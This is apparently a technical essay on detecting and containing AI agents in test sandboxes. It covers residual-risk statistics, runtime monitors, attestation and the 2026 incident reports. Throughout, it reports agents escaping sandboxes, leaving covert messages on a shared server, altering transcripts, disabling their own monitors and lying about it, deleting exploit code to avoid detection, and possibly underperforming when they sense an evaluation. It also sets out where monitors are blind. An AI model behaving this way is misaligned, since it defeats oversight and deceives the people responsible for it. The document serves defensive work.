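An agent's report may be incomplete because the agent thought a discovery unimportant, stopped looking once it had one route to its goal, or held back deliberately. OpenClaw worked out that it was in an evaluation, and AISI warns that an agent which knows this could underperform on purpose. Removing every clue may not stop an agent from recognizing a test, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest one. Wang and colleagues mention a case documented by Anthropic in which a model deleted the code it had used to exploit a flaw, to avoid detection.

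A developer should compare the agent's report with records that the agent did not write. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), simulated services such as email and scheduling run outside the sandbox, and each one logs every request it receives. If the log shows that an agent listed all the accounts on a server but its report never mentions the server, the developer knows to investigate that server. However, these logs cover only the declared services, so traffic through a path that nobody knew about would not appear in them.

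Some discoveries don't appear in any single agent's transcript. In the case of the two agents and the package server, A's transcript shows ordinary downloads and B's shows a list of package names, so a scanner that reads them separately may find nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues cite research by Adam Stein and others, who found that some failures can be detected only when a reviewer analyses many transcripts together.

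### What a different probe adds

Running the same agent again lets it try something new, but it may repeat its earlier mistakes. Mohl and colleagues found that two runs of the same scanner model agreed more than two different models did. The two models barely agreed on tool failures, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Disagreement between two models is useful if one catches what the other misses. GPT-5.4 missed 30% of the cases of access to the answer, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58%. If these misses were independent, both models would miss about 17% of the cases, and together they would find 83%. They found 75%, only five percentage points more than GPT-5.4 alone. The sample is too small to show that the misses overlap, but models from two companies may not be independent, since they may have learned from much of the same text. The second model helped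 more with unclear answer formats, where it raised recall from 0.45 to 0.61. Higher recall also comes with more false alarms for the developer to check.

A second model may add almost nothing when a flaw is easy to find. In Shao and colleagues' study of Frontier Science, two differently trained agents, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, had misleading scores in 65.0% and 69.7% of their passing runs, mostly for the same reason. Their agreement confirms that exposing the published papers was a serious flaw, but it gives no information about paths that neither agent tried.

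Changing the agent's instructions may matter as much as changing the model. Mohl and colleagues noticed that their scanners were more likely to flag a transcript when the agent had tried to get around the task than when it had attempted it in good faith. They suggest running agents instructed to look for shortcuts and then scanning those transcripts. For a sandbox, a developer could give one agent the normal task, ask another to map everything it can reach, and ask a third to send a message to a fourth in a separate container. The third agent would be searching most directly for the kind of channel that OpenAI's agents found on the package server, since the other two instructions might not lead an agent to try sending such a message.

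## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Suppose a developer runs an agent in a sandbox 300 times, checks every transcript and finds nothing wrong. The developer can then estimate how common a problem could be and still have gone unseen. This is an estimate of residual risk, the probability that further operation reveals a behaviour that testing has not yet shown. A complete test suite would support a stronger claim, a guarantee, but only under assumptions that few sandboxes meet.

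### What a series of clean runs supports

Let p be the probability that a single run violates the specification. Assume that p is the same in every run and that no run influences another. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean series would take a great deal of luck. The developer decides how much luck to allow for, usually α = 0.05, and finds the value of p at which a clean series has exactly that probability:

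(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If p were above the upper limit, a series of clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time, so the developer rejects those values with 95% confidence. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, just under 1%.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works well for 300 runs, but for ten runs it gives 30% when the exact limit is 26%.

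The 95% confidence level means that the method would mislead a developer whose sandbox was exactly at the limit 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular sandbox is safe, because that also depends on how likely a fault was before testing began.

A limit of 1% would still allow about ten violations in the next 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that those runs have at most a 5% chance of including a violation, the developer needs about 58,000 clean runs, or about 58 for each future run, however many are planned.

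Independence between runs matters most when the fault is in the environment. Suppose 1,000 clean runs took place in 20 separately built environments, with 50 runs in each. If a violation depends on what the agent happens to do, up to 0.3% of runs could contain one. But if a faulty environment causes a violation in every run, 50 runs there reveal no more than one would. The developer then has a sample of only 20 environments, and up to 14% of such environments could be faulty.

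### When the detector misses violations

So far the developer notices every violation that occurs. A detector with sensitivity s recognises a violation with probability s, so each run yields a recognised violation with probability p·s. Replacing p with p·s and solving for the number of runs gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − p·s).

Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to decide how many transcripts a reviewer must read to rule out a violation rate of 5%. They estimated about 75 for human reviewers, assuming people catch 80% of violations, and about 120 for an AI scanner that catches half. The formula gives 74 and 119. The table adds some of the sensitivities they later measured.

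| Detector | Sensitivity | Clean runs needed to rule out a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4, tasks open to guessing | 0.93 | 63 |
| People (assumed) | 0.80 | 74 |
| Scanner (assumed) | 0.50 | 119 |
| Sonnet 4.6, tool failures | 0.17 | 351 |
| Both models combined to reduce false alarms, tool failures | 0.10 | 598 |

The calculation assumes that people check every flag and remove all false alarms. If nobody checks, the false-alarm rate sets a floor for the limit, however many transcripts there are.

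Sensitivity is hard to measure. The estimate for GPT-5.4's search for tool failures was so uncertain that the required number of runs could be anywhere from 59 to 142. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed violations for a usable estimate. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, finding 100 requires reading about 1,000 transcripts.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. A scanner with a sensitivity of 0.5 might have a 50% chance of catching any given violation, or it might always catch half the kinds of violation and never the others. In the second case, 119 clean transcripts provide no evidence about the kinds it never catches, and scanning more transcripts wouldn't help.

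A flaw can also be present without any violation to detect. When Mohl and colleagues planted the correct solution in some environments, the models often did the task honestly anyway, and sometimes failed with their own answer. The transcripts rarely made the solution's presence clear. So p in the formula is the rate at which runs display a flaw, and it can be tiny even if the flaw is always present in the sandbox.

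### Behaviours seen exactly once

A zero-failure bound uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. The tests contain more information than that, because a system that keeps producing new behaviour, even harmless behaviour, probably has more to show. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to use this. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once in n tests, the probability that the next test shows something new is about

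f₁ / n.

This works because a test removed at random can stand in for the next one. The remaining tests lack its behaviour only if that behaviour appeared exactly once, which is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Suppose a developer sends 200 requests to the package server from the earlier example. The server delivers the package 150 times, reports that it does not exist 30 times, times out 12 times, rejects the credentials four times and delivers a partial file twice. Once it delivers an outdated version, and once it restarts halfway through. The specification allows all seven behaviours. Two of them appeared only once, so the chance that the next request produces a new behaviour is about 2/200, or 1%. Any violation would be a new behaviour, so the chance of one should be no higher than 1%. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.5% for the same tests.

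The 1% estimate has no stated confidence and rests on two events. If the server had restarted twice, the estimate would have been 0.5%. If every behaviour had appeared at least twice, it would have been zero, though undiscovered behaviours could still remain. The estimate also depends on how the developer groups results into behaviours. If every different delay in milliseconds counted as a separate behaviour, almost every request would produce a new one.

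### Software testing as a search for species

Ecologists have the same problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest they can only sample. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rain forest. They found 6,144 species and still had to estimate how many they had missed.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs. Each input is like an animal caught in the forest, and the software's behaviour on that input is like the animal's species. A species can be a path through the code, a crash, an information leak or any other distinct behaviour the tester can identify.

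In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not state how much testing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, and the company's testers decided when to stop mostly from experience.

The same paper gives formulas for estimating how many behaviours remain unseen and what further testing would reveal. If f₁ behaviours appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated number not yet seen is f₁²/(2f₂). For the package server this is 2²/(2·1) = 2, for a total of nine behaviours. Another 200 requests should reveal about 1.3 of the missing two and reduce the chance that the next request shows a new behaviour from 1% to about 0.4%.

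John Rushby objected to this kind of extrapolation in 1992. An engineer can test a few critical points on a bridge and draw conclusions about the rest, because a bridge responds smoothly to load. But in software, changing one character of an input can lead to entirely different behaviour, so testing one input gives little evidence about similar inputs. Programmers can also easily write a branch that almost no input reaches.

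Böhme answers that the estimate relies on frequencies, not on neighbouring cases being alike. It assumes nothing about how many behaviours there are or how rare they may be. This seems right to me, but it needs one addition.

If almost none of a fuzzer's inputs reach a certain branch, the next one is very unlikely to. But that probability depends on how the fuzzer chooses inputs, and someone who chooses them differently may reach the branch on the first attempt.

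The tests must also not affect one another, so Böhme suggests restoring the entire environment, including the operating system, before each one. The estimate covers only behaviour that the tester's tools can recognise. For example, a fuzzer may trigger a leak of private data but record it as an ordinary response.

### Searches that learn from their own results

Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and try variations on it, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. Böhme's first experiments suggested that this did little harm to the estimates. He ran AFL, a fuzzer of this type, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as testing continued.

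Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when the search adapts, a problem they call adaptive bias. Suppose 9,000 tests find nothing new, then the fuzzer reaches unexplored code, and the next 1,000 tests reveal 20 behaviours once each. The Good-Turing estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, although 2% of the last 1,000 tests found new behaviour. The estimate is low because it includes the long unproductive start, and a tester who trusts it may stop just as the search begins to succeed. The researchers propose two new classes of estimator to correct for this.

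The estimate can also be too high when each test shows many behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th test enters a long, rarely used part of the program, and the number of such pieces jumps to 1,021. The estimate rises to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

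Their remedy is to count tests instead of behaviours. Only three of the 100 tests contain anything that ran exactly once, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of the old method's. Counting this way suits AI agents because a run of many hours may produce hundreds of new events that all follow from a single discovery. The developer should divide the number of runs that contain something unique by the total number of runs.

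These methods treat a behaviour as either seen or unseen. A tester who compares paired runs may care more about how large the differences between them can get. For example, if the largest difference in delay so far is 40 milliseconds, could a much larger one still appear? *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the statistics of rare extremes to this question.

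### The numbers in Anthropic's review

In the July review by Anthropic, six of 141,006 runs had led to intrusions, or about 4.3 in 100,000. If every run carried this risk, 1,000 similar runs would have included at least one intrusion with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000043)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the company would have needed about 70,000 runs. A trial of 1,000 runs would most likely have been clean, and the rule of three would have put the rate below 0.3%. That would have been correct and of little use, since 0.3% of 141,006 runs is more than 400 intrusions.

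However, four of the six runs were attempts at the same evaluation. Another thousand runs might have produced many intrusions or none, depending on which evaluation they attempted. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs halves the rate and raises the 70,000 to about 141,000.

The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Anthropic's wider search brought the count to seven runs in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 in 100 million. This rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the earlier one because the wider search included many transcripts in which an intrusion was much less likely, not because the risk had fallen. The seventh run was not in the first set of transcripts, so reading more of that set could not have revealed it.

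Six is the number of runs with intrusions. It doesn't show how many runs had an open connection, or how many models used one harmlessly. Intrusions were so rare because a model had to notice the connection, find a real system and successfully attack it. The connection was there from the start of each affected run, so a direct connectivity check would have exposed it immediately, without 70,000 runs. When developers can test directly for the condition that makes an incident possible, doing so is much more efficient than waiting for an incident.

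### Why an agent is not a random sample

Direct tests work only for conditions that somebody has thought of. A capable agent makes statistical estimates of the rest less reliable in several ways.

An AI agent chooses its actions to achieve a goal, so a path that random inputs would find once in a billion attempts may be the obvious next step for an agent that has read the right configuration file. The agent's own record from past runs is better evidence, but only while its situation stays the same. An agent may ignore an open path for 10,000 runs and then find it on the first day the task is broken.

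Training makes this worse because it rewards whatever raises the score and so makes successful behaviour more common, which is adaptive bias in a new setting. OpenAI's agents introduced another form of this bias when they left notes for one another on the package server. Later runs could then build on what earlier ones had found, so a count of quiet runs from before the first notes would have been a poor guide to what happened in July.

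A new model changes the probabilities again, even in an unchanged sandbox. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did better here, but a developer cannot count on a new model being an improvement. Anthropic is also cautious about the figures because the models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

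A clean record therefore applies only to the combination of model, task and sandbox that was tested. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Clean runs on other exercises, however many, could not have supported a claim about that one.

### Options the developer cannot imagine

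Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a more general reason for doubt. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot be confident about what it can do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable within the game for a beginner, who cannot foresee its moves but knows that it will not act outside the game. In noughts and crosses, no intelligence can find a move that people have overlooked.

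In a stronger version, people would fail to recognise the winning option even if they saw it. Yudkowsky gives the example of asking somebody from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest shade or running water, but not an air conditioner. Even a blueprint of one would not help, because they do not know how pressure affects temperature. Thompson was in a milder form of this position with his evolved circuit.

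One reply is that we can estimate the probability of seeing something new without knowing what it will be. The Good-Turing estimate does this, and a beginner who cannot predict any of a chess program's moves can still predict from past games that it will win. This answers the weaker version of the objection if conditions stay the same, but not the stronger one, because a detector that cannot recognise a behaviour will record it as ordinary.

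A better reply is to limit what an agent can affect instead of predicting its strategies. However inventive an agent is, it has to act through some physical path. If a machine has no network hardware, the developer can rule out a message over the network without predicting how the agent might try to send one. Yudkowsky's own examples support this approach, because they show that an agent's options depend on its domain as well as its intelligence, and a developer can make the domain smaller.

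The reply depends on how well the developer knows the paths, which is in doubt. Still, the evidence so far suggests that this knowledge can help a great deal. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and got out through an ordinary internet connection. OpenAI's agents did exploit a previously unknown vulnerability, but it was in a server that the developers knew the agents could reach. Even without foreseeing the attack, the developers could have asked whether so many agents should share that server.

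## Detecting divergence while the sandbox is running

A sandbox that matched its specification during testing can stop matching it an hour later. An agent may create an account, an administrator may change a firewall rule, or a disk may fill up. To notice such changes, a developer has to keep comparing the running system with the specification. The comparison can cover which components are present, what software they have loaded, what data they hold, or how they behave.

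### Comparing the parts with a declared list

A configuration inventory lists what is on a system, including its files, running processes, user accounts and network connections. The developer derives a declared inventory from the specification, and a program regularly lists what is actually there and compares the two. The comparison reveals any components or connections that were not declared, and any declared ones that are missing. For each file, the inventory usually includes a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents change.

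On 26 June agents created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's package server, but OpenAI found evidence of an unauthorised account only on 5 July, after the server had stopped working. An hourly comparison of the server's accounts with the declared accounts could have revealed both on the day they were created, provided the agents could not change the list the server returned. It would not have revealed the message board, which required no new account.

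A periodic inventory can miss something that appears and disappears between runs. If the inventory runs once an hour and an agent opens a connection for ten minutes at a random time, the inventory has a one in six chance of catching it. Recording each connection as it opens catches the ones that close before the next run.

Producing the declared list by scanning a system that seems to work makes any existing fault part of the standard. In Anthropic's environments, such a scan would have recorded the open internet connection as normal.

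A list of stored rules can also be misleading. A standard minikube installation, for example, stores network policies but does not enforce them. The developer therefore has to test the rules as well as list them, for instance by regularly attempting a connection that should fail. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes of this kind, along with sensors on the host machines.

OpenAI has also introduced an inventory of running models since the summer. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each research task has its own identifier in a central system called Control Room, and the company constantly checks for models running outside it.

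### Checking which software a machine has loaded

An inventory program usually runs on the machine it describes, so an altered operating system could give it false answers. Remote attestation gets round this with a security chip that ordinary software cannot overwrite. As the machine starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before handing over control, and sends the hash to the chip. This is called measurement. The chip combines the new hash with the value it already holds:

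M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every measured program and on their order. A program that starts later can add to it but cannot remove the evidence of an earlier one.

To check the machine, the developer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs both this number and its final value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The developer verifies the signature and compares the value with the one the approved software should produce. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

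Attestation shows what software a machine loaded, but not how that software will behave. OpenAI's package server could have passed attestation, because the flaws that agents exploited were in the approved software, and leaving notes didn't require a flaw. Attestation also measures a program when it loads, so the value on the chip stays the same if an agent takes control of the program later.

Hashes can also identify the files a sandbox fetches while it runs. In July an OpenAI agent caused the package server to store an altered container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the altered image. A name can refer to whatever the server has stored under it, but a sandbox that requests an image by its hash would reject such a substitute.

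### Running a reference copy in step

Attestation normally leaves out the data that change as a system runs. To check these data in a simulated world or a small service, the developer can build a second copy, called the reference simulation, from the specification and give it the same inputs in the same order. After each step, a program calculates a digest of each copy's state by hashing the stored values that the digest covers. If the digests differ, the states differ too.

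Two states can differ for a while and then agree again, for example if a door in a simulated building opens wrongly and closes two steps later. To keep a trace of this, the program can include the previous digest in each new one:

D_t = H(D_{t−1} ‖ state_t).

Once two such chains differ, they stay different, so the developer can find the first differing step by bisection.

Suppose the developer of the two-agent sandbox runs it alongside a reference simulation for 16 steps. The reference follows the specification, so its server has no log. The digest covers the server's stock and the files in both containers. At step 16 the digests differ, so the developer checks earlier steps. The digests agree at step 8, differ at step 12, agree at step 10, and differ at step 11, so the first difference is at step 11. Finding the first difference in a run of a million steps would take about 20 comparisons.

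The developer replays both copies to step 11 and compares the full states. Agent B's container has a file listing A's package requests. B had just read the log on the real server and saved the result. The reference server had returned an error because it has no log.

However, the real server had already diverged at step 3, when A fetched a package and the server wrote the request to its log. The digest did not cover the log, so the digests matched until B copied the log's contents into a component that the digest did cover. If B had read the log without saving anything, the digests would have matched for all 16 steps. Bisection finds the first difference in what the digest covers, which may come long after the system first departed from its specification.

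To avoid missing changes, the developer could include everything on the disk and in memory in the digest. This may be practical in a simulated world if the digest also includes the state of the random number generator. In an ordinary computing environment, clocks, temporary files and the order of simultaneous requests differ even between two correct runs, so the developer has to exclude them to avoid constant false alarms. An agent could then store a message in whatever the digest leaves out.

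The reference also has to be independent of the system it checks. If Feldt had run two copies of his aircraft simulator, both would have recorded the excessive force as zero, and their digests would have matched.

### Checking events against rules about time

In runtime verification, a monitor checks events as they happen against rules about their order and timing. It does not need a complete copy of the system. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed a monitor with three verdicts. It reports a violation when no later events could satisfy the rule, and satisfaction when no later events could break it. Otherwise, it reports that the rule is undecided.

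| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never contacts an outside address | Yes, if it contains one contact | No |
| The agent eventually submits an answer | No | Yes, if it contains a submission |
| The agent opens no connection before the monitor starts | Yes, if a connection comes first | Yes, if the monitor starts first |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

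The monitor cannot decide the rule about requests from any finite trace. If a request is waiting, the answer may still come, and if none is waiting, the next one may go unanswered. If the rule requires an answer within five seconds, the monitor can report a violation if that time passes without one, though it still cannot confirm that every future request will be answered in time. A specification should therefore include deadlines wherever a delay would matter. If a run has a definite end, the monitor can settle all four rules at that point, but only for that run.

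For most confinement rules, as for the one about outside addresses, a monitor can catch a violation but can never confirm that a system that keeps running will always comply. Checking other requirements takes more than one trace, as the test for influence between two agents did.

Some failures consist of actions that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. An AI model often has to judge these sequences, because nobody has written a precise rule for what to look for.

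### Finding small changes in noisy measurements

Some measurements vary too much to check with an exact rule. If the package server normally takes about two seconds to deliver a package, a single delivery that takes 2.3 seconds is within the normal variation, but a long series of slightly slow deliveries may mean that something else is using the server. The residual r_t is the observation at time t minus the prediction. Expressing it in standard deviations of the normal variation makes its size easy to judge, since a residual of 1 is an ordinary fluctuation and 4 is very rare.

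In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a way to accumulate small residuals, now called the cumulative-sum or CUSUM detector. Starting from S₀ = 0, it calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t > h. The allowance k is subtracted each time so that ordinary noise does not build up. A common choice is half the shift that the developer wants to detect.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, suppose the residuals are 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.1. The sum goes from 0 to 0.7, 1.1, 2.2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.1, which triggers an alarm even though none of the seven deliveries was unusual enough to attract attention alone.

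A higher threshold h gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Statisticians describe this tradeoff using the average run length, the mean number of measurements before an alarm. The following figures for k = 0.5 are based on a standard table in Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control*. His detector detects both rises and falls, so it gives false alarms twice as often as the one here, which detects only rises.

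| Actual rise, in standard deviations | Average run length, h = 4 | Average run length, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 336 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the detection of a one-deviation rise by only two measurements. But with h = 5, a developer who takes one measurement a minute in each of 100 sandboxes would still have a false alarm about every nine minutes. Raising h further helps because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For h = 10, a widely used approximation by David Siegmund gives about 141,000 measurements between false alarms, or roughly one false alarm a day across all 100 sandboxes. The average delay in detecting a one-deviation rise is then about 20 minutes.

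These figures assume that the residuals are independent and follow a normal distribution. Server delays are often not independent, because one busy minute tends to follow another, and this makes false alarms more frequent. The developer should measure the false-alarm rate on clean runs before relying on the table.

A persistent rise smaller than k can also go unnoticed for a very long time. An agent that sends messages slowly enough may never cause a larger rise. If the developer keeps adjusting the prediction to recent measurements, even a large but gradual change can escape detection.

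### Measurements that the agent cannot alter

All these methods depend on measurements that an agent inside the sandbox may be able to change. METR found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident. A transcript with no sign of a violation is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless the developer can compare it with another source.

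Out-of-band observation supplies this second record using means that the sandboxed system cannot reach or alter. For example, a network device outside the machine can count the agent's requests. If the transcript contains 12 requests and the device counted 15, three are unaccounted for.

An agent can interfere with its own monitoring without planning an escape. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October, both during internal coding work. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat application, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, but a developer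 doesn't need to know the motive to prevent agents from changing their monitors.

OpenAI's September training guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This prevents later changes, but if an agent alters an output before it is stored, the developer will permanently keep a false record. For sensitive work, OpenAI now also has an automated investigator compare transcripts with network logs and other records.

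Those logs are out of band only if the agents can't reach them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by 19 July agents had full administrator access to a research cluster. They might have been able to alter any log kept there, so a developer should send the records to a separate system with its own credentials.

Control Room likewise works within the infrastructure that runs the models, so OpenAI can stop a model without relying on each research task to have its own way to shut down. OpenAI had found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which is easier when each task has to switch monitoring on itself.

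### The time between check and use

Even an accurate check applies only to the moment it runs. A program may confirm that a file is harmless and open it a second later, after an agent has replaced it. Kubernetes has a similar gap when a container starts before the network plugin has processed a new policy. The best protection is to make the check part of the action, as a firewall does when it allows or blocks each connection as it opens.

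Control Room comes close to this. Before a model produces an output, the software running it asks for permission, and if the permission service fails, OpenAI's frontier research models cannot run. But the software keeps recent permissions for a short time, so a model may continue for up to 35 seconds after someone decides to stop it. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

Checks on what an agent has done can take much longer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in frontier training and in internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an AI reviewer examines the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

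People also need time to review alerts. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under these rules, a model could continue for an hour after the system flags a concern, about as long as Claude Mythos 5's harmful package stayed online.

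### Alarms that nobody acts on

A developer can detect a divergence in time and still not act on it. Responders at OpenAI knew in June that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI had security tools in place, although it acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations.

OpenAI tested its newer monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. OpenAI had also used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, so the replay probably overstates how well they would detect something new. The replay also cannot show what the staff would have done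 with the alert.

An incident in September is better evidence, because it was new to the monitors. A model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

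A monitoring specification should state who receives each kind of alarm, how quickly they must respond and what happens if they do not. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when staff do not respond to an alert. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that in late October, alerts outside frontier training still reached people only during working hours, and OpenAI had switched alerts off for internal Codex use.

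### What developers have committed to monitor

In August OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and for all evaluations that involve tools. The rule applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July incident. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

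The system first runs inexpensive classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as many cases as possible, and more expensive AI reviewers filter out the false alarms. Because the classifiers may miss unfamiliar behaviour, the reviewers also receive a random 5% of the activity the classifiers don't flag. If a kind of violation never triggers the classifiers, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 59 independent occurrences reaches a reviewer. All activity from frontier training and internal Codex use goes straight to the reviewers.

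OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its own models continuously try to escape or to communicate where they shouldn't. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these tests have already found divergences, with agents escaping from their virtual machines and finding a way to communicate through the processor they shared. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

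Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers data up to 15 July, describes a system that reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards. For some activity, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which the incidents occurred, the system reviewed only a 0.2% sample. If Anthropic drew whole runs at random at that rate, the chance of selecting at least one of the seven runs that led to intrusions was about 1.4%. METR reviewed the report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards.

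Outside reviewers have also found faults in the monitoring systems. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found that very basic manipulation fooled the monitors. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex activity it was meant to cover might have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. In November the company agreed to let METR assess alignment and monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement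 with four firms*.

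## Finding the cause of unexpected behaviour

A developer who receives an alarm still has to find out what caused it. In the package-server example, agent B began fetching the same obscure packages as agent A, in the same order, although they had different tasks. At least five explanations fit this behaviour, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | What it predicts |
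|---|---|---|
| The AI used a declared capability in an unforeseen way | B worked out the list by itself | B produces much the same list when A is idle |
| A known component failed | The server sent A's replies to B | The component also fails when tested alone, and a working replacement ends the behaviour |
| An undeclared component or channel exists | B read the server's log | B's list changes when A's does, although every declared component passes its own tests |
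| The developer misread the specification | It lets both agents see recent requests | The behaviour recurs in a correct copy, and a second reader finds the clause that allows it |
| The observation was wrong | The recording tool filed A's requests under B's name | An independent record of B's traffic does not contain them |

It makes sense to start by rereading the specification and comparing independent records. Both checks are easy, and the other tests are of little use if the specification or the records are wrong. Unexpected behaviour can have more than one cause. In Anthropic's incidents, the internet connection was undeclared, and the models also attacked what they found through it.

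Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. No prediction follows from a single assumption. To predict that B's requests are unrelated to A's, the developer has to assume that the server and both containers work, that the list of connections is complete and that the records are accurate. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the developer cannot tell which by logic alone. A developer convinced that the list of connections is complete can always suspect an occasional fault in the server instead. The best the developer can do is test each assumption separately, using methods that do not depend on the others.

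### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for systems made of components. The method suits a new sandbox because it needs only the system's design and the observations, not statistics on how such systems usually fail.

The system description, SD, sets out how each component behaves if it is normal. It can leave open what an abnormal component does. OBS is the set of observations, and AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a set of components Δ for which

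SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

contains no contradiction, provided that no smaller set contained in Δ would also work. In words, the developer supposes that everything in Δ is broken and everything else works, and finds that this fits the observations.

Trying every subset of components takes too long, since n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Reiter therefore used conflict sets, an idea he took from Johan de Kleer. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the description and the observations, so at least one of them must be broken. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any component would stop it from being a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

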